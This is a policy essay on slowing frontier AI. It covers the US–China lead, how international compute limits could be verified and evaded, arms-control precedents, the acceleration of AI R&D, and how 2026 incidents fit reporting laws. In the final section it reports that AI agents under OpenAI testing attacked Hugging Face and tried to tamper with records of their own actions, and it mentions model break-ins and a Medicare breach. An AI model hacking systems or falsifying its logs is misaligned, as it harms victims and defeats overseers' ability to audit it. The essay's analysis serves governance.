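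All of these tests cover only models that outsiders can use. American companies often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would make it about nine months. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when measured by how far China could push the frontier by itself.

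### How long a lead lasts

If a leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its normal speed, a rival that keeps its own speed catches up after L/(1 − v) months. If the leader slows to half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 7/0.5 = 14 months.

But a rival that learns from the leader also slows down when the leader does. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers read about techniques that already work and buy training material after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. Suppose drafting accounts for half of China's progress. If American companies drop to half speed, Chinese companies drop to 75%, and the gap closes half as fast as it would if they kept going at full speed.

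| Leader's speed | Months until caught if the rival's speed is unchanged | Months until caught if half the rival's progress comes from drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 140 |
| 75% | 28 | 56 |
| 50% | 14 | 28 |
| Stopped | 7 | 14 |

If the rival's speed is unchanged, the leader gains the same amount of extra time at every speed in the table. At half speed, the leader takes 14 months to make 7 months of progress, which gives safety researchers 7 extra months. At 90% speed, it takes 70 months to make 63 months of progress, which also gives them 7. Slowing more sharply only uses up the lead sooner. Drafting doubles the extra time to 14 months. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead can't provide an extra year without drafting, and even with it the United States would have to give up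 nearly all of its lead.

The evidence for drafting is indirect. The Institute for Progress estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, and the institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

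ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. A rival that started 13.5 months behind and worked alone at full speed would catch a leader moving at half speed after 27 months, close to the 28 in the table. But Chinese companies might be better at working alone than these estimates suggest, since they have had little reason to try while copying was easy.

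A six-week delay like Anthropic's uses up an eighth of a 12-month lead over China, or a quarter of a six-month one. It uses up a much larger share of a lead over other American companies. Amodei says these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. OpenAI and Google would gain most from Anthropic's restraint, which helps explain why he wants a law that slows all of them.

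This arithmetic counts every month of progress as equally valuable, but a leader that slowed down just before recursive self-improvement took off might give up far more.

### What companies do when rivals carry on

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. While it waited, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became a household name. Claude came out the following March.

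Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, promised to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published by Semafor, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's June proposal for a global pause was also conditional. Fudan University, in Shanghai, interpreted it as requiring leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with checks, so both the United States and China would have to take part. Tech Trenches objected that a company never has to keep a pledge that applies only if every rival joins.

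Yet Anthropic has held back without waiting for its rivals. It withheld its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei later said probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November it delayed pretraining, although no rival had promised to do the same. These decisions are evidence that competition doesn't make all unilateral restraint impossible.

The delay is still consistent with the February policy if Anthropic thinks its lead is significant. It is also less of a sacrifice than it looks, because it was partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft, and keeping rivals from stealing its best model protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. But Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which suggests that it expected a real disadvantage.

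Rivals have copied Anthropic's easier measures more readily than its harder ones. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's September call to slow down, according to Alberto. Google still went ahead with its Gemini 4 releases, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

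Those releases don't show how Google responds to a rival's delay, since it must have begun work on the models well before Amodei's November essay. There is even less evidence about China, because Kimi K3 came out before the American companies slowed down, and a few weeks of delay at two of them would be hard to detect in the next Chinese models.

In early 2025, Amodei wanted export controls to keep the United States two years ahead so that it could spend part of that time on safety, according to Xataka. He now estimates the lead at one year at most.

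### Evidence that could settle it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect answers to train other models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected this way by 90% to 99%. These measures may serve as a test of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. If it depends heavily, the American lead should grow over the next year from about 7 months towards 13. If the lead stays the same, Chinese developers depend on American ones less than ChinaTalk thinks, and the United States would lose more of its lead by slowing down.

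The experiment isn't well controlled. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and Anthropic expects people to find ways around its defences. Customers can also see a coding agent's actions even when its reasoning is hidden, so Chinese companies can still learn from those actions. Changes in chip supply would affect the gap too. CAISI and AISI could make the result easier to interpret by running the same private tests on every leading Chinese model and publishing each gap in months. They would also need scores for unreleased American models, or they would keep underestimating the lead.

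Better measurements would not show whether China would slow down if the United States did. To find out, the United States could offer a small exchange in which the leading companies in both countries delay their next large training run by six weeks. A refusal would support Bessent's view. If China accepted, each government would still need a way to check the other country's data centres for secret training of the delayed models.

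## Could a limit be checked and enforced across borders?

If China accepted the six-week delay, American inspectors would have to find out where China's AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether China has undeclared sites. Chinese inspectors would have to find out the same about the United States.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this job into four checks. Each country first declares its large clusters of chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors then check that:

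1. each declared job happened as described;
2. the declared jobs obeyed the rules;
3. the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
4. no undeclared clusters exist.

A country that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden sites, the country will build a hidden site, and the 95% rate will hardly matter.

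Inspectors also need a rule that lets them measure compliance. A company that has to delay its next large training run could instead keep training its last model and call the result an update. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Ways to find chips and watch them

| Method | What it can establish | Ready in 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Sales records cover most chips | Chips in the hands of smugglers or secretive owners |
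| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Yes, if governments grant access | A view of what the chips compute |
| Power meters and repeat runs | Whether the declared work explains a site's activity | In part | Tests that a determined cheater can't fool |
| Network taps | What data moves in, out and around a cluster | Small pilots | Redesigned hardware for the most thorough version |
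| On-chip security | A signed record of each job | Limited versions, probably hackable | Much more secure chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Potentially any violation | Yes | Evidence of how reliable they are |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could use existing hardware to check compliance with some agreements, and that with serious effort they could check compliance with rules for data centres within a few years.

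A chip registry would start from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15% of the chips, though it looked just for the largest sites. New chips are much easier to follow because few companies can make them.

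Inspectors could confirm a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a coded question from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip can seem farther away than it is by answering late, but it can't seem nearer unless someone has copied its secret key to another machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also suggests that governments could test such checks on export controls first and use them in an international agreement later. The Chip Security Act would let Washington do some of that testing, but Beijing may be slow to trust a tool that Washington built to keep chips out of China.

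On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as they got access, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites even during construction, looking for hidden rooms and pipes, and AI inspectors could do the same. However, a camera pointed at a rack of chips can't show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model.

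To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat a random stretch of it on computers that both sides trust. If a company says that a day's training turned one set of weights into another, the repeat should give nearly the same result. Power meters would show whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity used. If a cluster runs at full power for 100 days and its owner declares 60 days of work, inspectors can ask about the other 40. A cheater might invent results or pad honest jobs with useless calculations, and researchers don't yet have complete defences against either trick.

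Network taps copy some of the data that moves through a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, since everything that enters or leaves must pass through it. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to allow them. The pilots are still small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own test on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a second project by the start-up Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo builds this kind of equipment, so it stands to gain from an optimistic account, but a test controlled by people trying to defeat the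 equipment is a good way to find out whether it works.

On-chip security could give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of every job. Confidential Computing lets inspectors test a secret model inside a locked part of the chip and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But attackers keep breaking such features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips would cost about $600 billion.

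### Inspectors inside the laboratories

People can report things that devices miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A government building a similar model in secret would have to keep hundreds of people quiet or use a much smaller team. Using a smaller team will become easier as AI takes over more of the research.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could police a slowdown today. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories, much as embedded evaluators do. They could read but not change internal messages, code and computer logs. Companies already record much of this material, and inspectors could use AI models to search it. They might enforce rules that can't be checked by metering power use, such as a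 limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised.

The obvious objection is that Chinese inspectors would learn how American companies train their models. AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal those secrets anyway. A determined intelligence agency may be able to, but a stolen file is less useful than months of reading the code with colleagues on hand to explain it. If part of the American lead comes from better methods, the United States would give up more than China. Using citizens of third countries as inspectors would reduce this problem.

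Inspectors could also overlook evidence available to them, as OpenAI's own staff did before the attack on Hugging Face. They would have less experience with the company's systems, and its managers might be trying to hide what they were looking for, though inspectors would at least have no product launch to protect.

All of this covers only the laboratories that a country admits to having.

### How many chips a secret run needs

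The chance of finding a hidden site depends heavily on its size, and the size depends on how much computing a cheater needs. An Nvidia H100 does about 10^15 operations a second. Training typically achieves about 40% of that speed, so in 100 days one chip does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing a run's size by this figure gives the number of chips. For power, Koopmanschap and Barten use roughly 1 megawatt (MW) per 1,000 H100s.

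| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | How the site would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | A large data centre with heavy cooling equipment |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | A building with the sort of cooling a hospital or hotel might have |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.29 MW | About three shipping containers |

Satellites would probably find the 29,000-chip site. A data centre of 10 MW or more usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. That is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. A government might still avoid detection by hiding the site, for instance underground.

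Satellites have almost no chance of finding 290 chips in three containers. The containers' air conditioners look like those on ordinary buildings, and their electricity use would not stand out among millions of businesses. If a million H100-class chips are unaccounted for, they would be enough for about 34 secret training runs of 10^26 FLOP or about 3,450 of 10^24 FLOP.

A cheater can make even the large run harder to detect by using fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, at the edge of what satellites reliably detect, 10^26 FLOP would take 289 days instead of 100. With 1,000 chips it would take nearly eight years, by which time the resulting model would probably be worth little. Secret frontier runs are therefore hard to hide for now because of their size, as long as inspectors can find sites in the middle of this range by other means.

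Low limits are also harder to enforce at declared sites. If inspectors can account for 95% of the work at a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% is equivalent to the work of 5,000 chips. That is enough to complete a secret run of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 19 months. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would therefore be much easier to enforce than the 10^24 ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by also monitoring groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

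### Why a fixed limit weakens

The faster training becomes more efficient, the faster a compute limit weakens. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level in language models had been halving about every eight months, nearly a threefold efficiency gain each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, after four years. If AI-assisted research doubled the yearly gain to a factor of six, it would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

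The same 100-day run would need 36 H100s instead of 2,900 at the slower rate, and two or three at the faster one. A company could then defeat the purpose of a 10^25 limit while staying far below it. Inspectors would also have trouble, because a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need fewer than 10,000 H100s after a year at either rate. It would need fewer than 1,000 after two years at the faster rate, or a little more than three at the slower.

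These figures probably overstate how quickly small clusters would become dangerous, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Researchers with less computing power might also find fewer improvements, which would help a pause last longer. But even if progress is slower than expected, a ten-year agreement has to last two and a half times as long as the four years in the example.

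Two other trends weaken a compute limit. One is distributed training across many distant sites. Sending data between sites slows training, but the slowdown shrinks as methods improve. The other is post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, which can make a legal model much more capable. The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which 29 H100s could reach in 100 days.

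Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up with better methods, but each cut would bring more companies, universities and countries under inspection and raise the cost. They could also restrict research into such methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests scanning prompts and outputs on monitored chips for forbidden research, and reviewing training data. This would keep a new method out of the largest known data centres, but not out of a secret one. It would also require software to read everything people ask AI models on those chips.

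Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to control the newest capabilities while societies prepare defences against them. They don't expect any regime to hold back a given capability indefinitely. A compute limit could provide time to prepare for some years, but only if governments expect the limit to weaken and use that time to build defences.

### Lessons from arms control

Slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Those treaties at least show that hostile powers can inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each could inspect the other's bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory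 at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years. The factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so inspectors could X-ray what left it.

The Votkinsk arrangement would work well at a chip factory, where inspectors could count the chips that leave and follow them to a declared data centre. It would work less well at the data centre because a chip, unlike a missile, can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes. AI Frontiers argues that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build one, while they would learn a great deal from reading a laboratory's code.

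The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The inspections had worked on the weapons that existed in 1987, whereas an AI agreement would have to deal with new AI systems every few months.

A less famous treaty is more like a compute limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but they argued for years over how to measure an explosion from abroad. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test on its soil, in the Joint Verification Experiment, and the treaty came into force in 1990. An AI version could be simple, with each side hiding an undeclared job in a test cluster and letting the other side's inspectors look for it. The Institute for Progress wants Washington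 to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. An experiment like this would fit that proposal and might have some support in both countries. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, see checks of this kind as a way to widen what the two governments can agree on.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspections. It came into force in 1975 and banned an entire class of weapons, but gave nobody a right to inspect. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but got detailed evidence only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged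 the programme in 1992.

This is a serious warning against relying on whistleblowers. If tens of thousands of people could keep a secret weapons programme going for more than a decade, a few hundred AI researchers might manage a secret training run. AI inspectors would have a somewhat easier job, since a biological laboratory can look like a vaccine plant and doesn't need a 29 MW power supply. The comparison fits better for small clusters and research on better methods, which are hard to see from outside.

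The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November resembles this convention more than it does the INF Treaty. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how outsiders could, because nobody can tell from watching an attack whether a person approved it.

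In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of 224 studies of what treaties achieve, with a meta-analysis of the 82 better ones. They found that treaties had mostly failed to have their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms, not transparency or oversight arrangements, seemed able to make treaties in other areas work better.

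That finding may overstate the effect of enforcement, because governments may accept enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply. The average treaty is also a poor guide to an agreement that two superpowers might make after a frightening accident. Still, the finding suggests that even excellent inspections may not be enough to make an AI agreement work if there is no plan for acting on what inspectors find.

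### After inspectors find a violation

Inspectors would usually find signs of cheating rather than proof. Suppose one of 1,000 large data centres is cheating, and monitoring flags 95% of cheats but also 2% of honest sites. It would flag about 20 honest sites and probably the cheating one, so a flagged site would have less than a 5% chance of being guilty. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would nearly always be punishing an honest site.

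Baker and colleagues therefore propose a series of steps. The inspecting side first asks for an explanation, then investigates, then demands closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster, and only then imposes penalties. These steps are sensible but take time. If suspicion arose on day 150 of the 289-day secret run on 10,000 chips, 60 days of diplomatic argument and a 30-day inspection would leave only 49 days to stop it. The agreement would need deadlines, and perhaps a rule that a site shuts down whenever its owner refuses an inspection.

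Governments would also have to decide whom to blame for a violation. A company might cheat without its government's knowledge, or a foreign customer might rent the chips under a false name. One solution is to require cloud companies and host governments to report violations they discover. A government that reports a company promptly is probably not its accomplice. If inspectors find the violation first, there is more reason to suspect the government. The government's own courts can then punish the company, which is much easier than punishing a superpower.

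Nobody has a good way to punish a superpower that breaks a limit. The IAEA refers serious cases to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto sanctions. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely on penalties that each side can impose alone. The most obvious is to resume training, which needs no vote and is a threat every government would believe. But people who wanted the limit because they fear advanced AI would then be starting a second dangerous project in response to the first.

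Trade law offers a more measured approach. When a country wins a dispute at the World Trade Organization, it can get permission to impose tariffs in proportion to the harm it suffered. For AI, the penalty could be the loss of chip deliveries or the closure of some data centres, which would slow the violator without speeding up anyone else. These penalties would not hurt all countries equally. China still depends on foreign chipmaking equipment, so losing access to it would hurt, whereas the United States would suffer more from losing Chinese rare earths than from losing Chinese chips. None of these penalties would stop a government that expected secret training to give it a decisive advantage, and the only threats left against it would be sabotage and force.

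Hardware could also help enforce a limit. A chip could require a new digital licence every few weeks and slow down or stop without one, so an undeclared cluster would soon become useless. This would require tamper-proof chips, which do not yet exist, and would not affect chips already in use. It would also let whoever issued the licences shut down the chips used by another country's hospitals, banks and researchers, as well as those used for forbidden training runs. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would make abuse less likely. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which each country licenses its own chips while the other side monitors how many licences are issued. Inspectors would then see how many chips were running but could not turn any off.

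## Can step-by-step rules keep up with the technology?

A government can regulate companies on its own soil or in its own market without foreign inspectors. But it has to notice a problem, agree on a rule and enforce it before AI changes so much that the rule no longer fits. In June 2026, Amodei worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policymakers' first moves were already at least a year behind. How far behind they are depends on how fast AI is improving, which is hard to measure in the newest models with the usual methods.

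### How fast AI is improving

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, and times those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. Human time serves as a measure of a task's difficulty, and an agent that completes a two-hour task usually does so much faster than a person.

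Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Anthropic says task length now doubles roughly every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Its examples imply a faster rate, since going from 4 minutes to 720 in two years takes about 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

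The measure stopped working for the strongest models in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, nobody can tell how long a task would have to be for the model to fail half the time. The four-month doubling was therefore measured only up to the spring of 2026 and is extrapolated after that.

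METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against reading too much into the lower values. The tasks are tidy and a computer can score them, whereas most real work is messier, and agents do worse on messy tasks. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace a day and a half of a senior engineer's work.

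Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI's index is less likely to hit a ceiling because it draws on 37 tests, so harder tests can still measure progress once models master the easier ones. Epoch AI thinks the index has risen faster since early 2024, but public models show little sign of further acceleration since then.

Unreleased models do show a speed-up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and used the company's own version of the index. They found that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when they include other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about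 twice as fast, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but withholding the evidence leaves legislators to decide how urgently to act based on a number they can't verify.

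### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Regulators could probably adapt to AI that improves twice as fast as before. They would have much more trouble if each improvement made the next one come sooner.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development (R&D) work that AI did by itself under loose supervision grew from 1% to 26% between March and August. In informal polls in October, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

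Even accurate answers would not mean that AI was improving 12 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and a company can run only as many as its chips allow. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. In the spring, Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it was then seeing.

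Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding people and chips. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They make the next idea easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable models, which then help with the search. The authors measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

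(effect of algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on new discoveries) > 1.

For AI progress to be self-sustaining, they calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The index is rising by 14 points a year, so a gain of 9% per point multiplies productivity by about 3.3 over a year, while 15% would multiply it by about 7.1. This is the best evidence that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the data are poor, and they think the gain per point has been growing.

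A second paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), considers what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who have warned about its dangers, co-wrote it, as did OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because a growing workforce of AI researchers more than makes up for good ideas getting harder to find, and slows if r is below 1.

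Earlier estimates for three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. On the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks. During those five weeks, a developer in California might not owe the state even one of its quarterly summaries of internal risks. An incident report filed on the last permitted day, the fifteenth, would arrive after five months' worth of progress at today's rate.

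The evidence is preliminary, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a shortage of chips would probably prevent an explosion. The paper's practical conclusion is easier to accept than its forecast. Governments need to write their emergency rules beforehand, because normal policymaking would be too slow once such an acceleration began.

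### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could not fine a company for breaking them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

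The table shows how much METR's task length would grow during some of these delays at the older and newer doubling times. The task lengths for the later periods are beyond what METR can measure.

| Delay | Months | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's first frontier bill introduced until SB 53 took effect, February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 | 10 times | 54 times |
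| EU duties for general-purpose models until the power to fine, August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| New York's RAISE Act signed until it takes effect, December 2025 to January 2027 | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| The EU's postponement of its main high-risk duties, August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 | 4.9 times | 16 times |

A law can remain just as useful after an eightfold rise in task length. If it requires a company to tell anyone whose computers its model has entered, that duty is as useful for an agent that can handle 12-hour tasks as for one limited to four-minute tasks. Compute thresholds become outdated much faster because training keeps getting more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year up to 2026. If the same rate held for larger models, a result that took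 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act became law would have taken about 1.5 × 10^24 by the time the Commission could issue fines under it.

The postponement in the last row covers AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending, so it has little to do with frontier models. A separate delay, to August 2028, covers AI inside products such as medical devices. The EU postponed these duties mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Even if legislators had voted faster, they might still have had to wait for engineers to agree on the tests.

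### What regulators have enforced

The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months, so the number of fines would be weak evidence of whether the Act works. Cases normally start with a request for information, and the Commission can fine a company that gives a false answer. It can also test a model itself and order changes. Its record under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that enforcement will take a while. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, a gap of six doublings at a four-month doubling time.

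Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce commitments that a company has worded itself.

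State officials can act quickly when the harm is obvious. In January 2026, within weeks of reports that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, California's attorney general used existing laws to order the company to stop. It is harder to judge whether a model has sped up research too much, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

Anthropic's framework includes warning thresholds for how far AI accelerates the company's research. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version and thought it might well be more than double. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed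 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as well.

This shows that a reader of the public report would have been more reassured than a reader of the private one. It doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its framework, because the estimates fall on both sides of 2. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint when it reviewed the company's February report. It found that the report's conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support because of a small staff survey and other weaknesses. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

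METR could make these comparisons because Anthropic gave it access, but a state official with only the published documents could not. A company can also legally weaken its framework, because SB 53 allows major changes as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The rules and the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a fair test of these laws because legislators wrote the laws before anyone knew what such an incident would look like. Each deadline in the table runs from the date by which the developer is known to have identified the incident.

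| Incident | Identified by | California's 15-day deadline | The EU code's 5-day deadline | Developer first told the victim or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August, if the deception clause applied | 25 July, if the code covered models under test | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | 24 July | Probably no duty | 29 July, on the same condition | 27 July |
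| Australia's Medicare portal | 12 August | Probably no duty | 17 August, on the same condition | 10 September |

Because nobody was injured, any duty to report the Hugging Face attack under California's SB 53 depends on the law's deception clause. Chan and colleagues note that the agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty. But the clause also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could dispute that there was one.

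The EU code doesn't require an injury before a report is due, but the AI Act exempts work done before release, which would let a company argue that it owed no report on a model it had never sold. That argument is weaker for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was already on sale. The Commission could not have fined anyone for a missed report in July, because its powers began in August.

In the first two rows, the companies disclosed the incidents before either deadline, so the laws would have added little beyond requiring what they did anyway. For the Medicare breach, however, a report to the EU by 17 August would have reached officials there 24 days before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government, though nothing would have obliged the EU to pass it on.

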